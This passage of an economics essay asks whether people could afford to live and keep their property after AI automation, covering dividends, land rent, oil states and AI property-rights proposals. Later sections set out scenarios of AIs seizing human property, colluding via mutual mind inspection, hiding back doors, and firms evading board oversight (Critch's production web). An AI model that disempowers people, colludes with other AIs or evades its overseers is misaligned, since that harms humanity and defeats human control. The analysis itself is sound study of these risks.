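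L Rudolf L makes a similar calculation for private charity in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, that wealth would have to double 16 times before the gifts could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take 16 months in an economy that doubled every month, or about 227 years at 5% annual growth. The calculation measures wealth by how much of what people need it can buy, so if habitat becomes more expensive, wealth in dollars would have to double more times.

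### A dividend from rent

If land makes habitat expensive, landowners receive the extra money, and governments could tax it. Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on land, unlike a tax on other capital, can't drive it abroad or reduce how much of it there is. But they don't think land taxes could stop inequality from growing, because a government can collect at most the rent, and natural resources account for only about 5% of income.

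Keeping people alive takes much less money than making them equal. Today 5% of world output would come to about $750 per person. If output grew tenfold and resources kept the same share, it would be $7,500, more than enough for a $5,000 habitat. If land prices rose faster than output, a dividend paid from land rent would rise with them, when people most needed it. The world has about four acres of ice-free land per person, so an equal share of all land rent would cover the rent on about four average acres, however high rents went. One person's food and home now take about half an acre, although cropland and city plots cost more than average land, and people need other things as well.

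No government collects land rent for the whole world. If Bangladesh taxed only its own land and divided the revenue equally among its people, each would get the rent on a fifth of an acre.

### The case that governments would pay

Barnett and colleagues expect rich societies to support people who don't work, because they already do. Farm families once needed their children's labour, but stopped sending them to work after machines made the families richer. Public spending on pensions, health care, disability and similar needs has grown from less than 10% of national income in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% in developed countries today.

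They also argue that the rich have too little political power to stop this. Studies find that campaign spending barely changes how people vote, and if wealthy people could abolish progressive income tax and large welfare programmes, they would presumably have done so already. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), cites studies showing that wealthy Americans have far more influence over policy than anyone else. But one of those studies, by Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues, found that donations had little effect on how legislators voted. Large welfare budgets are better evidence than either set of studies, though they come from a time when governments depended on ordinary people for taxes, soldiers and work.

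Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. This is plausible, since the payments would cost about $40 trillion a year, or about 13% of a $310 trillion economy. But more than four fifths of federal revenue now comes from income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages, so the government would need to tax something else. The same $40 trillion would give everyone on Earth $5,000 a year. Barnett and colleagues say that people without capital might "perhaps even starve", and call that risk small only for citizens of high-income democracies.

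### What Qatar shows

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity's future to Qatar, with people in the place of citizens and AI systems in the place of migrant workers. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, but only citizens are eligible for most welfare benefits. Citizens can retire at 50, and their minimum pension is over $5,700 a month.

Qatar shows that a state can be generous to people whose work it hardly needs. It doesn't need their votes either, because a hereditary emir governs the country and a 2024 referendum ended elections to its legislative council. But citizens run the ministries, courts and security forces, and the emir depends on their loyalty. They also number only a few hundred thousand, so gas revenue can easily pay for their benefits.

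Migrants produce much of what Qatar consumes, but this gives them no claim on the pension fund. They get paid because Qatar needs their work, and many send money home. The World Bank estimated that poor and middle-income countries received $685 billion this way in 2024, over three times what rich countries gave in official aid. After full automation, a family in Nepal would lose this income and still not be citizens of a richer country. The comparison suggests that people who help to run a wealthy state may do very well, but it gives little reason to expect the same for people outside that state.

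### States that no longer need their people

L Rudolf L argues that governments have had selfish reasons to treat people well since the Industrial Revolution. A country with educated, healthy and fairly free workers produced more, collected more tax and fought better than its rivals. Machines that replace these workers remove those reasons and make a general strike harmless. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that includes a version of L Rudolf L's, predicts that governments and companies would then stop investing in people. Schools, wages and unemployment benefits would earn them nothing, so they could do this without hating anyone.

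Pensions are a problem for this argument, because retired people produce little, yet in many rich countries they receive more public money than anyone else. This is probably because retired people vote and, as *The Intelligence Curse* itself points out, governments also look after people who can remove them from power. Governments could therefore keep supporting people whose labour is no longer needed, wherever elections still decide who governs. But according to L Rudolf L, only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies.

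Carvalho doubts that voters would keep their influence. In the 19th and 20th centuries, European elites shared wealth and power partly because they feared strikes and revolution. If robots did the work and AI systems helped suppress dissent, elites would have less to fear and no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful, partly because governments also have to listen to people who could do great damage. A commenter on their essay replied that such a threat would give a state reason to want fewer people moving around freely.

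*The Intelligence Curse* adds that a country which taxes AI firms to support its people could fall behind one that doesn't. How far behind depends on the cost. Suppose two countries start at the same size, and each could grow by 20% a year if it reinvested everything it produced. If one spends 3.3% of its output on its people while its rival reinvests everything, it grows by 19.3% a year, and after 50 years the rival is about a third larger. If it spends a third of its output, it grows by 13.3% a year, and the rival ends up 17 times larger. Competition is therefore a weak reason to expect countries to neglect their people while supporting them takes a small share of output, but a strong one if the cost keeps pace with output.

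L Rudolf L doesn't expect mass poverty if AI becomes powerful enough. The essay says governments could pay for a basic income, and that the greater danger is a static society in which nobody can move up. It also says large falls in inequality have nearly always followed war, revolution, state collapse or plague. This is a reason to doubt that wealth will become more equal, but governments have often provided pensions and food aid without such disasters.

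### What oil states did with the money

Governments that live on oil or minerals already earn most of their income without much help from their people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of two such countries, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

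Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they need to do so to stay in power. Oman's welfare spending fits this explanation, since Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion. If Eibl and Hertog are right, autocrats made rich by AI might not follow Oman's example, because rulers with robot soldiers might not worry about rebellions.

*The Intelligence Curse* also cites the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day despite the country's roughly $24 trillion worth of minerals. This example is weaker evidence because the minerals are still in the ground, so they haven't given the government income to share or steal, and because decades of war have caused much of the poverty.

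Norway invested its oil money for the public. The state's fund is now worth $2.3 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. That is about $410,000 per Norwegian, and spending 3% of it a year would provide over $12,000 each. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which seems to matter. A 2019 study cited in *The Intelligence Curse* found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada also stayed democratic while resource money helped them industrialise. International IDEA's *Tackling the Resource Curse* discusses studies suggesting that democracies manage such wealth better, but warns that many of these studies have flaws that make it hard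 to draw conclusions.

On this evidence, Americans have a better chance of sharing in AI wealth than people in a new AI autocracy would. But all these countries needed human soldiers, police and officials, and a fully automated state would not.

### Proposals for sharing AI wealth

The largest current proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. Companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales would hand over half their stock to a public fund as a one-time tax. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% yearly dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Those payments would use up nearly all of the $350 billion dividend, leaving almost nothing at first for the health care and housing that the fund is also supposed to support. The fund would have to be about 15 times larger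 to pay everyone the poverty guideline.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged Sanders's AI sovereign wealth fund bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that it has been in committee since the day Sanders introduced it. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that government influence in boardrooms would create perverse incentives. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports the criticism that Norway's fund, which Sanders praises, never owns more than 10% of a listed company.

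OpenAI prefers voluntary gifts of stock. It proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 and later discussed giving the government 5% of the company, with other leading American labs doing the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as very preliminary. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued the stake at $42.6 billion. That is $125 per American, and a 5% annual payout on it would be about $6. Even if every company covered by the Sanders bill gave 5% of its stock, the dividend would be about $100 per person a year.

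When TIME asked President Trump in the autumn of 2026 about taking government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might," according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted to put such shares into "Trump accounts" for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had wanted a sovereign wealth fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a levy on AI firms to support workers who lose their jobs. A bill announced in April 2025 would only set up a commission to study the idea of a national fund (Office of Congressman Morgan McGarvey, 2025).

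Some public dividends and grants already exist, but they are small or cover few people.

| Scheme | What it provides | Status | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | About $1,000 a year | In committee | Everyone in America |
| OpenAI's 5% stake | About $6 a year | Early talks | Americans |
| Trump accounts | $1,000, once | Law since 2025 | American children born 2025 to 2028 |
| Alaska's oil fund | $1,000 in 2025 | Paying since 1982 | Residents of Alaska |
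| Norway's oil fund | About $12,000 a year per person | Running | Norwegians, through the state budget |

A single gift of capital has to grow for a long time before anyone could live on it. At 5% a year, $1,000 given at birth grows to about $2,400 by age 18. At 30%, it grows to about $112,000. But if habitat cost rises 10% a year during the same boom, the sum needed to retire permanently grows from $75,000 to $417,000. Trammell and Patel worry that people would spend such gifts, and suggest that governments might have to limit how fast they can spend them.

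Yearly dividends avoid that problem, but politicians can cut them. Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Someone with no other income could not absorb a cut that large.

### Money that stays at home

None of these American plans would pay anyone abroad. If the Sanders fund divided its dividend among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $44 a year. The closest thing to a stake for humanity is the OpenAI stake held by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose stated aim is to benefit everyone. The foundation held about a quarter of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025. With OpenAI valued at $852 billion, a quarter is worth about $27 per person on Earth, but nobody outside the foundation has a right to any of it.

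Countries without AI firms could try to tax foreign ones, but Carvalho expects them to collect little. An AI company can place its patents in a tax haven and charge its local branches so much for using them that the branches report hardly any profit. About 140 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, partly to prevent this. In January 2026 they exempted American-based groups from the tax's main rules. Taxes on spending would also raise little if most people had no income to spend.

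Fast growth would make capital even harder to tax. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the old factories where they are but puts all new money into the other country. With annual returns of 5%, it takes over eight years for the lower-tax country to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the higher-tax one, but with returns of 100% it takes about seven months. Countries can punish tax havens today because the havens are small, but a haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

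Poor countries do better in Carvalho's alternative scenario. If advanced AI is cheap to build and run, every country could have its own systems, and a few American companies wouldn't collect most of the profit. Poor countries would still need chips, robots and power stations, but their own governments could tax the owners.

Aid might eventually be enough to live on if habitat stays cheap. Rich countries gave about $210 billion in 2024, or 0.33% of their national income. If they kept giving the same fraction while their economies grew a hundredfold, aid would come to about $3,200 a year for each of the 6.5 billion people elsewhere. But several large donors have cut their aid budgets since 2024, and wages could vanish long before economies grow that much.

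### Who would run short first

Countries that depend on selling labour would probably be the first where people could no longer afford to live. Remittances, garment exports and call-centre work would shrink, and aid or public dividends would not replace them. National income could still rise if foreign investors built automated mines and data centres there, so the income of people who owned nothing would be a better warning sign than average income.

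*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A shift from wage taxes to taxes on AI companies would show that a government no longer needed its people's work. But the government would also need that shift before it could support them, so it makes sense to track T ÷ h as well, the fraction of habitat cost that public payments cover for someone with no other income. For an American receiving only the Sanders dividend, that fraction would start at about 7%.

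## Whether human property would be respected

A property right consists of a record of ownership and somebody able and willing to enforce it. If a retiree owns $500,000 of shares, her broker's computer lists them under her name, and the company pays her dividend because a court would order it to if it stopped. Her house is hers because a land registry names her as the owner and the police will remove anyone else who moves in.

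The Cherokee had a legal right to their land, but the government did not enforce it. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no power over their territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 federal soldiers forced the Cherokee off the land.

People now enforce property rights, and they have their own reasons to want property to be safe. Police officers own homes, judges have pensions, and governments need workers to tax. After full automation, machines would keep the property records, patrol the streets and probably fight the wars. If they reliably obeyed human orders, property would be as safe as the people giving the orders allowed. If AI systems instead had goals of their own and were too strong for people to stop, people would keep their property only if the AIs had some reason to leave it alone.

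### A country to retire in

Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree with no skills to sell cares more about low prices and neighbours who won't rob her than about whether the locals share her values. If robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects people's savings to buy them a comfortable life. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many of their descendants alive, even if richer owners outbid them for sea views.

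Many people already own property in countries where they can't vote. British pensioners in Spain can't vote in its general elections, for example, but Spanish courts protect their flats. Spain also wants their spending, however, and would like more of them to come. Machines that could make everything for themselves might gain nothing from having more human retirees, so the safety of human property would depend almost entirely on Hanson's condition that humans and machines live under the same law.

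### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), tries to explain why AIs would want one law. Assadi asks why the rest of America doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for every other American. The other 49 states could change the constitution, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main thing stopping them is that nobody's property would feel safe afterwards. People would stop working and investing, so there would be less to buy with the loot. His example is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized crops and banned private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon gave up the policy. (Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so the policy wasn't the only cause.)

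AIs that owned property would have the same worry, because an AI that helped to rob people might be robbed next by the other AIs. Assadi therefore wants to let AIs own things and earn wages, since an AI that owns nothing has nothing to lose from a revolution. The incentive to respect property wouldn't depend on people being useful, popular or armed, so it could protect someone who lives entirely on dividends.

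The risk of later losing their own wealth could deter AIs from taking human property, but how strongly depends on how much people own. Suppose people hold a fraction s of all wealth, and the AIs could take it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI would multiply its wealth by 1 ÷ (1 − s). If doing this also created a chance q that the AI would later lose everything, it would break even on average when q equals s.

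| People's share of wealth (s) | What each AI gains by taking it | Risk of losing everything that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Ten times as much wealth | 90% |
| 50% | Twice as much | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% more | 0.1% |

AIs' fear of setting a precedent would therefore protect people fairly well once they owned only a small share of the economy, but poorly while they still owned nearly all of it. AIs would be more cautious than the table suggests if seizing property damaged the economy or if they disliked risk. But people would still have to get from the first row of the table to the last without having their property seized.

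Assadi names three situations in which the fear wouldn't protect human property. One AI might become so powerful that it needed nobody else. A group of AIs might be so good at acting together that they didn't need property rules to avoid fighting. Or AIs might agree that only AIs can own things. The first would most likely come from software that improved itself explosively. In January 2026, Assadi put the chance of such explosive improvement at 5% to 10%.

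### What trade is worth and what an attack is worth

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have property, but for a different reason. They model AIs and people as two players who each choose whether to attack the other. AIs attack by permanently disempowering people, and people attack by shutting the AIs down or retraining them to want something else. The scores for each outcome are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

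| | People are peaceful | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AIs are peaceful | AIs 3,000, people 3,000 | AIs 0, people 5,000 |
| AIs attack | AIs 5,000, people 0 | AIs 1,000, people 1,000 |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, if people are peaceful, AIs get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. If people attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever people do, and people face the same payoffs. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both stayed peaceful. Salib and Goldstein think present law encourages this outcome because AI companies own their systems and can delete them at will.

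A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose people then exploited peaceful AIs without destroying them, and the scores in the top right cell changed from 0 and 5,000 to 1,500 and 3,500. AIs would rather obey and get 1,500 than rebel and get 1,000, while people would rather have 3,500 than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. But small changes in the scores can remove this benefit. If the score for attacking a peaceful opponent were 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AIs at least 1,000 to keep them obedient, and would end up with less than 3,000. The AIs might also doubt that people would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

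Contracts do better in the model because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without courts, a cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. If the victim can sue, the cheat gets only 2, while an honest trade gives each side 3. An attack yields 5,000 but can happen only once, whereas trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001. AIs would need the right to make contracts, to keep what they earned and to sue anyone who damaged them.

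Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which treats a gain as worth less the later it comes. They say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. At a discount of 0.06% per trade, an endless series of 3s is worth 5,000, and at any higher rate it is worth less than the attack. With one trade a day, 0.06% comes to about 24% a year, so an AI could be fairly impatient and still do better by trading. With one trade a year, almost any impatience would make the attack worth more. So would a chance of more than 1 in 1,667 per trade that people will soon have nothing left to sell.

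Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side has to trust the other. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in the long run. An AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking first. It should choose peace only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that people will choose peace too. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of one in six is enough. Salib and Goldstein hope that giving AIs rights would show them that people meant to trade.

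People also need something to sell, and the earlier sections give reasons to doubt that their work will be worth much. Salib and Goldstein think AIs might pay people to maintain servers if chips were scarce, since keeping people alive uses no chips. But they concede that if energy were scarce, AIs would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. Their model therefore fails in the same conditions that would make food and power expensive.

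The damage a war would do could still protect people who had nothing to trade. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40%, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more. If AIs instead had a 99% chance of winning, they could expect about 79% and people 0.8%. Both sides would still be better off with a deal, but people's share might be anywhere from 0.8% to about 21%. People could therefore avoid a war and still lose nearly all their property, though 0.8% of a vast economy might be enough to live on.

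### The dispute over *Capital in the 22nd Century*

Trammell and Patel's prediction that the owners of capital will receive nearly all income started an argument about whether today's owners would still own anything. In *Dos Capital*, a reply written the same week, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but says the prediction depends on people remaining the main owners of capital, making sensible decisions about it when machines can outthink them, and having their claims respected even if these grow to include whole galaxies. He finds this combination absurd. He also points out that Trammell and Patel call for heavy taxes on wealth, which would themselves be a mild breach of property rights.

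Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that the essay treated human property law like a law of physics. He compared this to writing a claim of ownership on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said property ownership hadn't been robust to changes this large in the past.

Mowshowitz sees trouble whether or not AIs have property rights. If they can't own anything, they will struggle to do business. If they can, they will invest better than people and legally end up with nearly all the capital. People's share would shrink, but people could still afford to eat if their absolute wealth held up. The greater danger is that AIs would agree to take people's wealth while continuing to respect each other's. Mowshowitz expects this if people don't lose their wealth quickly enough, and says it has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth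 and little power.

If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* explains how AIs could take people's property without frightening one another. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief, and AIs might feel the same way about taking things from people. They might also be able to inspect each other's minds to check whether they could trust each other. If that was too hard, they could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build another AI to act for them all. People couldn't join these arrangements, because they wouldn't be able to tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

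Assadi doubts that AIs would find this so easy. Neural networks are hard to understand even for the AIs that run on them, and an AI that helped to build a joint enforcer could hide a back door in it. The table of shares shows roughly how good the inspection would have to be. If people owned 0.1% of all wealth, an AI would have to be about 99.9% sure that robbing them wouldn't lead to its own ruin. If they owned 90%, it could expect to gain from robbing them even if it were very suspicious of its partners.

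### When everyone can see who is next

People fear the precedent set by a seizure of property most when they don't know where the seizures will stop. In 1789 France's revolutionary government took over the Church's land, about 6% of the country. French nobles bought some of it. By 1792 the government was confiscating the land of people who had fled the Revolution, including many nobles.

But governments have also taken property from one group for years while everyone else's stayed safe. Until the late 19th century, an English woman's money and goods generally became her husband's when she married. The rule covered millions of wives, yet men still trusted their banks. In 1942 the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes on the West Coast, while other Americans went on buying and selling land as before. Many of those forced out had to sell farms and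 shops within days for a fraction of their value. They later claimed $148 million in compensation and received about $37 million.

Portugal's Inquisition kept seizing the wealth of rich merchants of Jewish descent and using it to find more victims, even though this frightened other people. According to a history that Salib and Goldstein quote, foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese because they couldn't recover a loan once the Inquisition had jailed the borrower. The Inquisition kept the money, and the rest of the country bore much of the cost. AIs that took human property might similarly leave other AIs to deal with the damage.

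People are an unusually safe group for AIs to rob, because an AI can be certain that it will never become human. Assadi illustrates this with the pastor Martin Niemöller's poem about the Nazis, in which the speaker stays silent until they come for him. As Assadi tells it, Niemöller turned against the regime when it began to target Christians with recent Jewish ancestors, including members of his own congregation. The Nazis had expanded the category of people they targeted to include some he thought of as his own, but it would be much harder to expand the category "human" to include AIs.

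Assadi replies that people and AIs needn't end up on opposite sides. Obvious differences between groups usually don't lead to war, and mixed alliances of people and AIs might compete with other mixed alliances. He thinks denying AIs any rights would make the division between them and people more dangerous, as slavery did by giving enslaved people a common enemy. He also notes that Amazon doesn't rob the man who sells ice cream on the beach, despite being far better organised. But the same police protect both, and because no clear line separates small firms from large ones, Amazon's suppliers would have good reason to worry if it started robbing people.

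People would therefore be safer if their property was hard to separate from that of AIs. If human pension funds and AIs owned the same companies and lent each other money, seizing the humans' shares could leave some AIs with bad debts. Whoever seized the shares could avoid this by taking over the debts too, so shared ownership would help deter theft but couldn't be relied on to prevent it. The argument about precedents is most convincing when AI develops slowly, many AIs compete, and people already own only a small share. Fear of setting a precedent would do little to stop a few AIs that trusted each other from taking human property while people still owned most of the world.

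### Losing a home without a crime

People could also lose their homes even if courts and land registries worked perfectly. In 1879 the American writer Henry George proposed a tax equal to the full rental value of a piece of land, whatever the owner does with it. AIs that wanted to put land to its most productive use might favor such a tax.

Suppose a server farm would pay $100,000 a year for an acre. Under a full land tax, someone with a small house and its solar panels on 0.02 acre would owe $2,000 a year. If she also owned the half acre of farmland that fed her, she would owe $52,000. Owning land would no longer protect her from rising rents, because her tax would be as high as the rent on the same land. If she couldn't pay, the authorities would sell her land and evict her, even though her title was valid.

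The tax needn't ruin anyone if the government returns the money. If only people received it, an equal share of all land rent would be worth the rent on about four average acres. But if 8 trillion AIs each got the same share as 8 billion people, a person would get the rent on about 0.004 acre. The most frugal way of living in the earlier estimates, with food made from electricity, takes 0.025 acre, so each person's share would cover about a sixth of the rent.

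A tax on all wealth could do the same to someone who lives on shares. If habitat cost rises 2% a year, a 2% wealth tax that cuts her return from 5% to 3% raises the capital she needs from $500,000 to $1.5 million. With a 3% tax, no amount of capital would cover her habitat cost forever. Politicians might introduce such a tax to pay for other people's food and not mean any harm, but she would need a matching exemption or a dividend.

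Young workers could already vote to take everything from the old. They don't, because they expect to be old themselves, they care about their parents, and such a vote would be hard to organise. Only the last reason applies to an AI that will never retire and has no human parents. AIs would also have reason to fear the precedent, since they would presumably form factions of their own, and a majority that taxed one minority out of existence could do the same to another. That fear is weaker here, because a tax that nominally falls on everyone doesn't look like theft.

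Salib and Goldstein raise the same problem for AIs. If AIs couldn't vote, a human government might tax them so heavily that their property rights were worthless. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants often can't vote either, and that few governments tax them that heavily, because doing so would lose those governments the benefits of trade. People who live on dividends and produce nothing can't count on that protection.

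### Who kept their wealth, and who lost it

In some places, the French nobility came out of the Revolution weaker but not ruined. Bernard Bodinier, in *La noblesse et les biens nationaux dans le département de l'Eure*, found that nobles had owned nearly a quarter of that part of Normandy. They bought Church land early on, then lost property when many of them fled. Relatives bought some of it back, and in 1825 the restored monarchy granted the exiles and their heirs about a billion francs in compensation. However, *The French Revolution and the Empire*, an encyclopedia article, concludes that nobles in the country as a whole never fully recovered materially.

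Most nobles stayed in France during the Revolution. The Siècle, a history podcast, gives a disputed estimate that about 15% left. The state mainly confiscated land from those who fled or were condemned by the courts, so a family could keep its land by leaving someone at home. The survivors also had money, legal knowledge and, after 1814, a friendly king. People who lost control to far more capable machines could hardly expect to regain it, so this case is better evidence about ordinary revolutions than about AI.

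American Indians are a closer comparison, because they faced a society that soon had far greater numbers and force. Tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887, when Congress began to divide reservations into private plots and open much of the rest to settlers. By 1934 they had about 48 million, a loss of nearly two thirds. Much of that land was lost through legal sales. Full title to a plot made it taxable, and many owners who couldn't pay the taxes lost their land to the county.

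Assadi argues that the earlier removal of the Cherokee was a mistake even from the settlers' point of view, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers and so made later wars worse. He may be right about these consequences, but the settlers still took the land and became rich on it. Their own land titles remained secure, which would matter to an AI deciding whether to take human property in the same way.

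Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which taking everything made sense for those who did it. British settlers arrived in 1803 and met several thousand people who had no central authority to negotiate with. After a war and forced removal, 47 people were left in the government's settlement by 1847, although others have descendants today. Assadi concludes that the danger is greatest when a powerful society suddenly meets a weak one, and that AIs that develop within the human economy would be less likely to behave this way. That is plausible, but Tasmania also shows that people can lose the means to live when their land is taken, regardless of what they could afford.

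Some groups have kept their wealth long after losing power. Assadi notes that Britain ruled India without confiscating all its property, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The British found it cheaper to govern through the princes than to replace them. When the princes joined independent India, the new state guaranteed them tax-free pensions in its constitution. Parliament abolished the pensions in 1971. A guaranteed income from an AI economy could also be abolished once nobody needed the recipients' cooperation.

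Britain's aristocrats have kept much of their land despite losing political power. The House of Lords lost its veto over budgets in 1911, but aristocrats and gentry still own about 30% of England, according to an estimate by the land campaigner Guy Shrubsole. They share courts and voting rights with millions of ordinary homeowners, who might worry about their own houses if the state started seizing estates. Unless AIs similarly relied on the same legal protections as people for their own property, the aristocracy is a poor guide to whether human property would be respected.

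### How failure would look in law

The first sign might be a change in how officials value land. American states let farmers pay property tax on what their land is worth as farmland, even if a developer would pay much more. At the average cropland price of $6,020 an acre, a 1% tax is about $60. If the state taxed the acre on what it would be worth to a server farm paying $100,000 a year, the bill could be $25,000. Lawmakers might present this as a tax on idle land, with wheat fields and gardens counted as idle.

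Weaker compensation would be another sign. American governments can take land for public use if they pay a fair price, and in 2005 the Supreme Court allowed the city of New London to take homes for a private development that it hoped would create jobs. Many states then tightened their rules. If they loosened them, an AI company might be able to acquire a whole district by promising enough growth. Even a payment made in good faith could be too small if prices were rising fast. With land prices rising 29% a year, a payment based on the original price that arrived three years late would buy less than half as much land.

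Legislatures might also make AI-run firms legal persons, able to own land and sue in their own name as ordinary companies do. This need not hurt anyone, and on Assadi's argument it would give AIs a reason to defend property law. It would be dangerous if people didn't get matching protection, such as a tax-free plot big enough to live on or a right to replacement housing before eviction. Separate courts or rules for disputes between people and AI firms would be the most telling change. Hanson's hopes depend on AIs using the same law as everybody else, and under separate rules they could weaken human property rights without risking their own.

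## Whether owners could still direct what they own

A retiree who owns $500,000 of shares needs courts to enforce her property rights, but she also needs the companies to be run for her benefit. Most shareholders have little idea what their companies do from day to day, so they rely on directors, auditors and journalists to notice when managers waste or steal company money. If AI systems ran companies too fast for any of these people to follow, the retiree might keep all her shares but get less and less from them.

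Even a small loss would be expensive, and she might never notice it. With a 5% return and a habitat cost that starts at $15,000 and rises 2% a year, her $500,000 lasts forever. If her managers diverted one percentage point of that return for their own purposes, she would need $750,000 to fund the same spending forever, and her $500,000 would run out after about 56 years.

### Boards that stop checking

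The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story about how companies could keep running after they had stopped working for people. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes roughly these steps:

1. Software companies sell "management assistants" that read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software run their staff directly, and at some firms it replaces the chief executive. Firms that don't use it fall behind.
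2. The most automated firms make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. Between them they cover materials, property, construction, utilities and manufacturing, and can operate without outsiders. Critch calls this a production web. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
3. People get a flood of very cheap goods. Human-run banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors without a paper trail. Lawsuits fail because competition law looks for harm to consumers, who are doing well.
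4. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them.
5. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals leave out human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anybody, so less and less of what they make reaches people, who eventually run out of farmland, water and air.

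In another version, banks automate quickly enough to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Critch thinks competition would lead to the same outcome by many routes, whoever took the lead.

In a discussion below the story, Critch explained how boards lose control. At first, a board meets its AI chief executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. The board goes ahead anyway because its rivals have done the same, though every board wishes the others would stop.

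### Would a loyal company let its owners starve?

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that a company run for its shareholders could compete as hard as any other and then let them decide how to spend the proceeds. If food ran short, he argued, a loyal AI chief executive would work as hard to secure food as to build factories. He called the companies Critch described misaligned, meaning that their AI systems weren't trying to do what their owners wanted. He considers an AI that keeps its board happy with each decision while leading the board members to their deaths to be a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

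Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. Each AI does what its board asks, even when the board asks it to go faster, and each time the company drifts a little further from what people want. Critch warned against treating "almost perfect" as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The warning is fair if small errors build up, but a board that could still correct the errors would keep them from building up.

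Both accepted that supporting people would cost little in the long run. Christiano imagined someone who saves 95% of their income while the average is 99%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of it has fallen by about half, so they own roughly 5,000 times as much as before. They can still buy about five times as much of what they need if its price has risen 1,000-fold, but only about half as much if its price has risen as fast as the economy.

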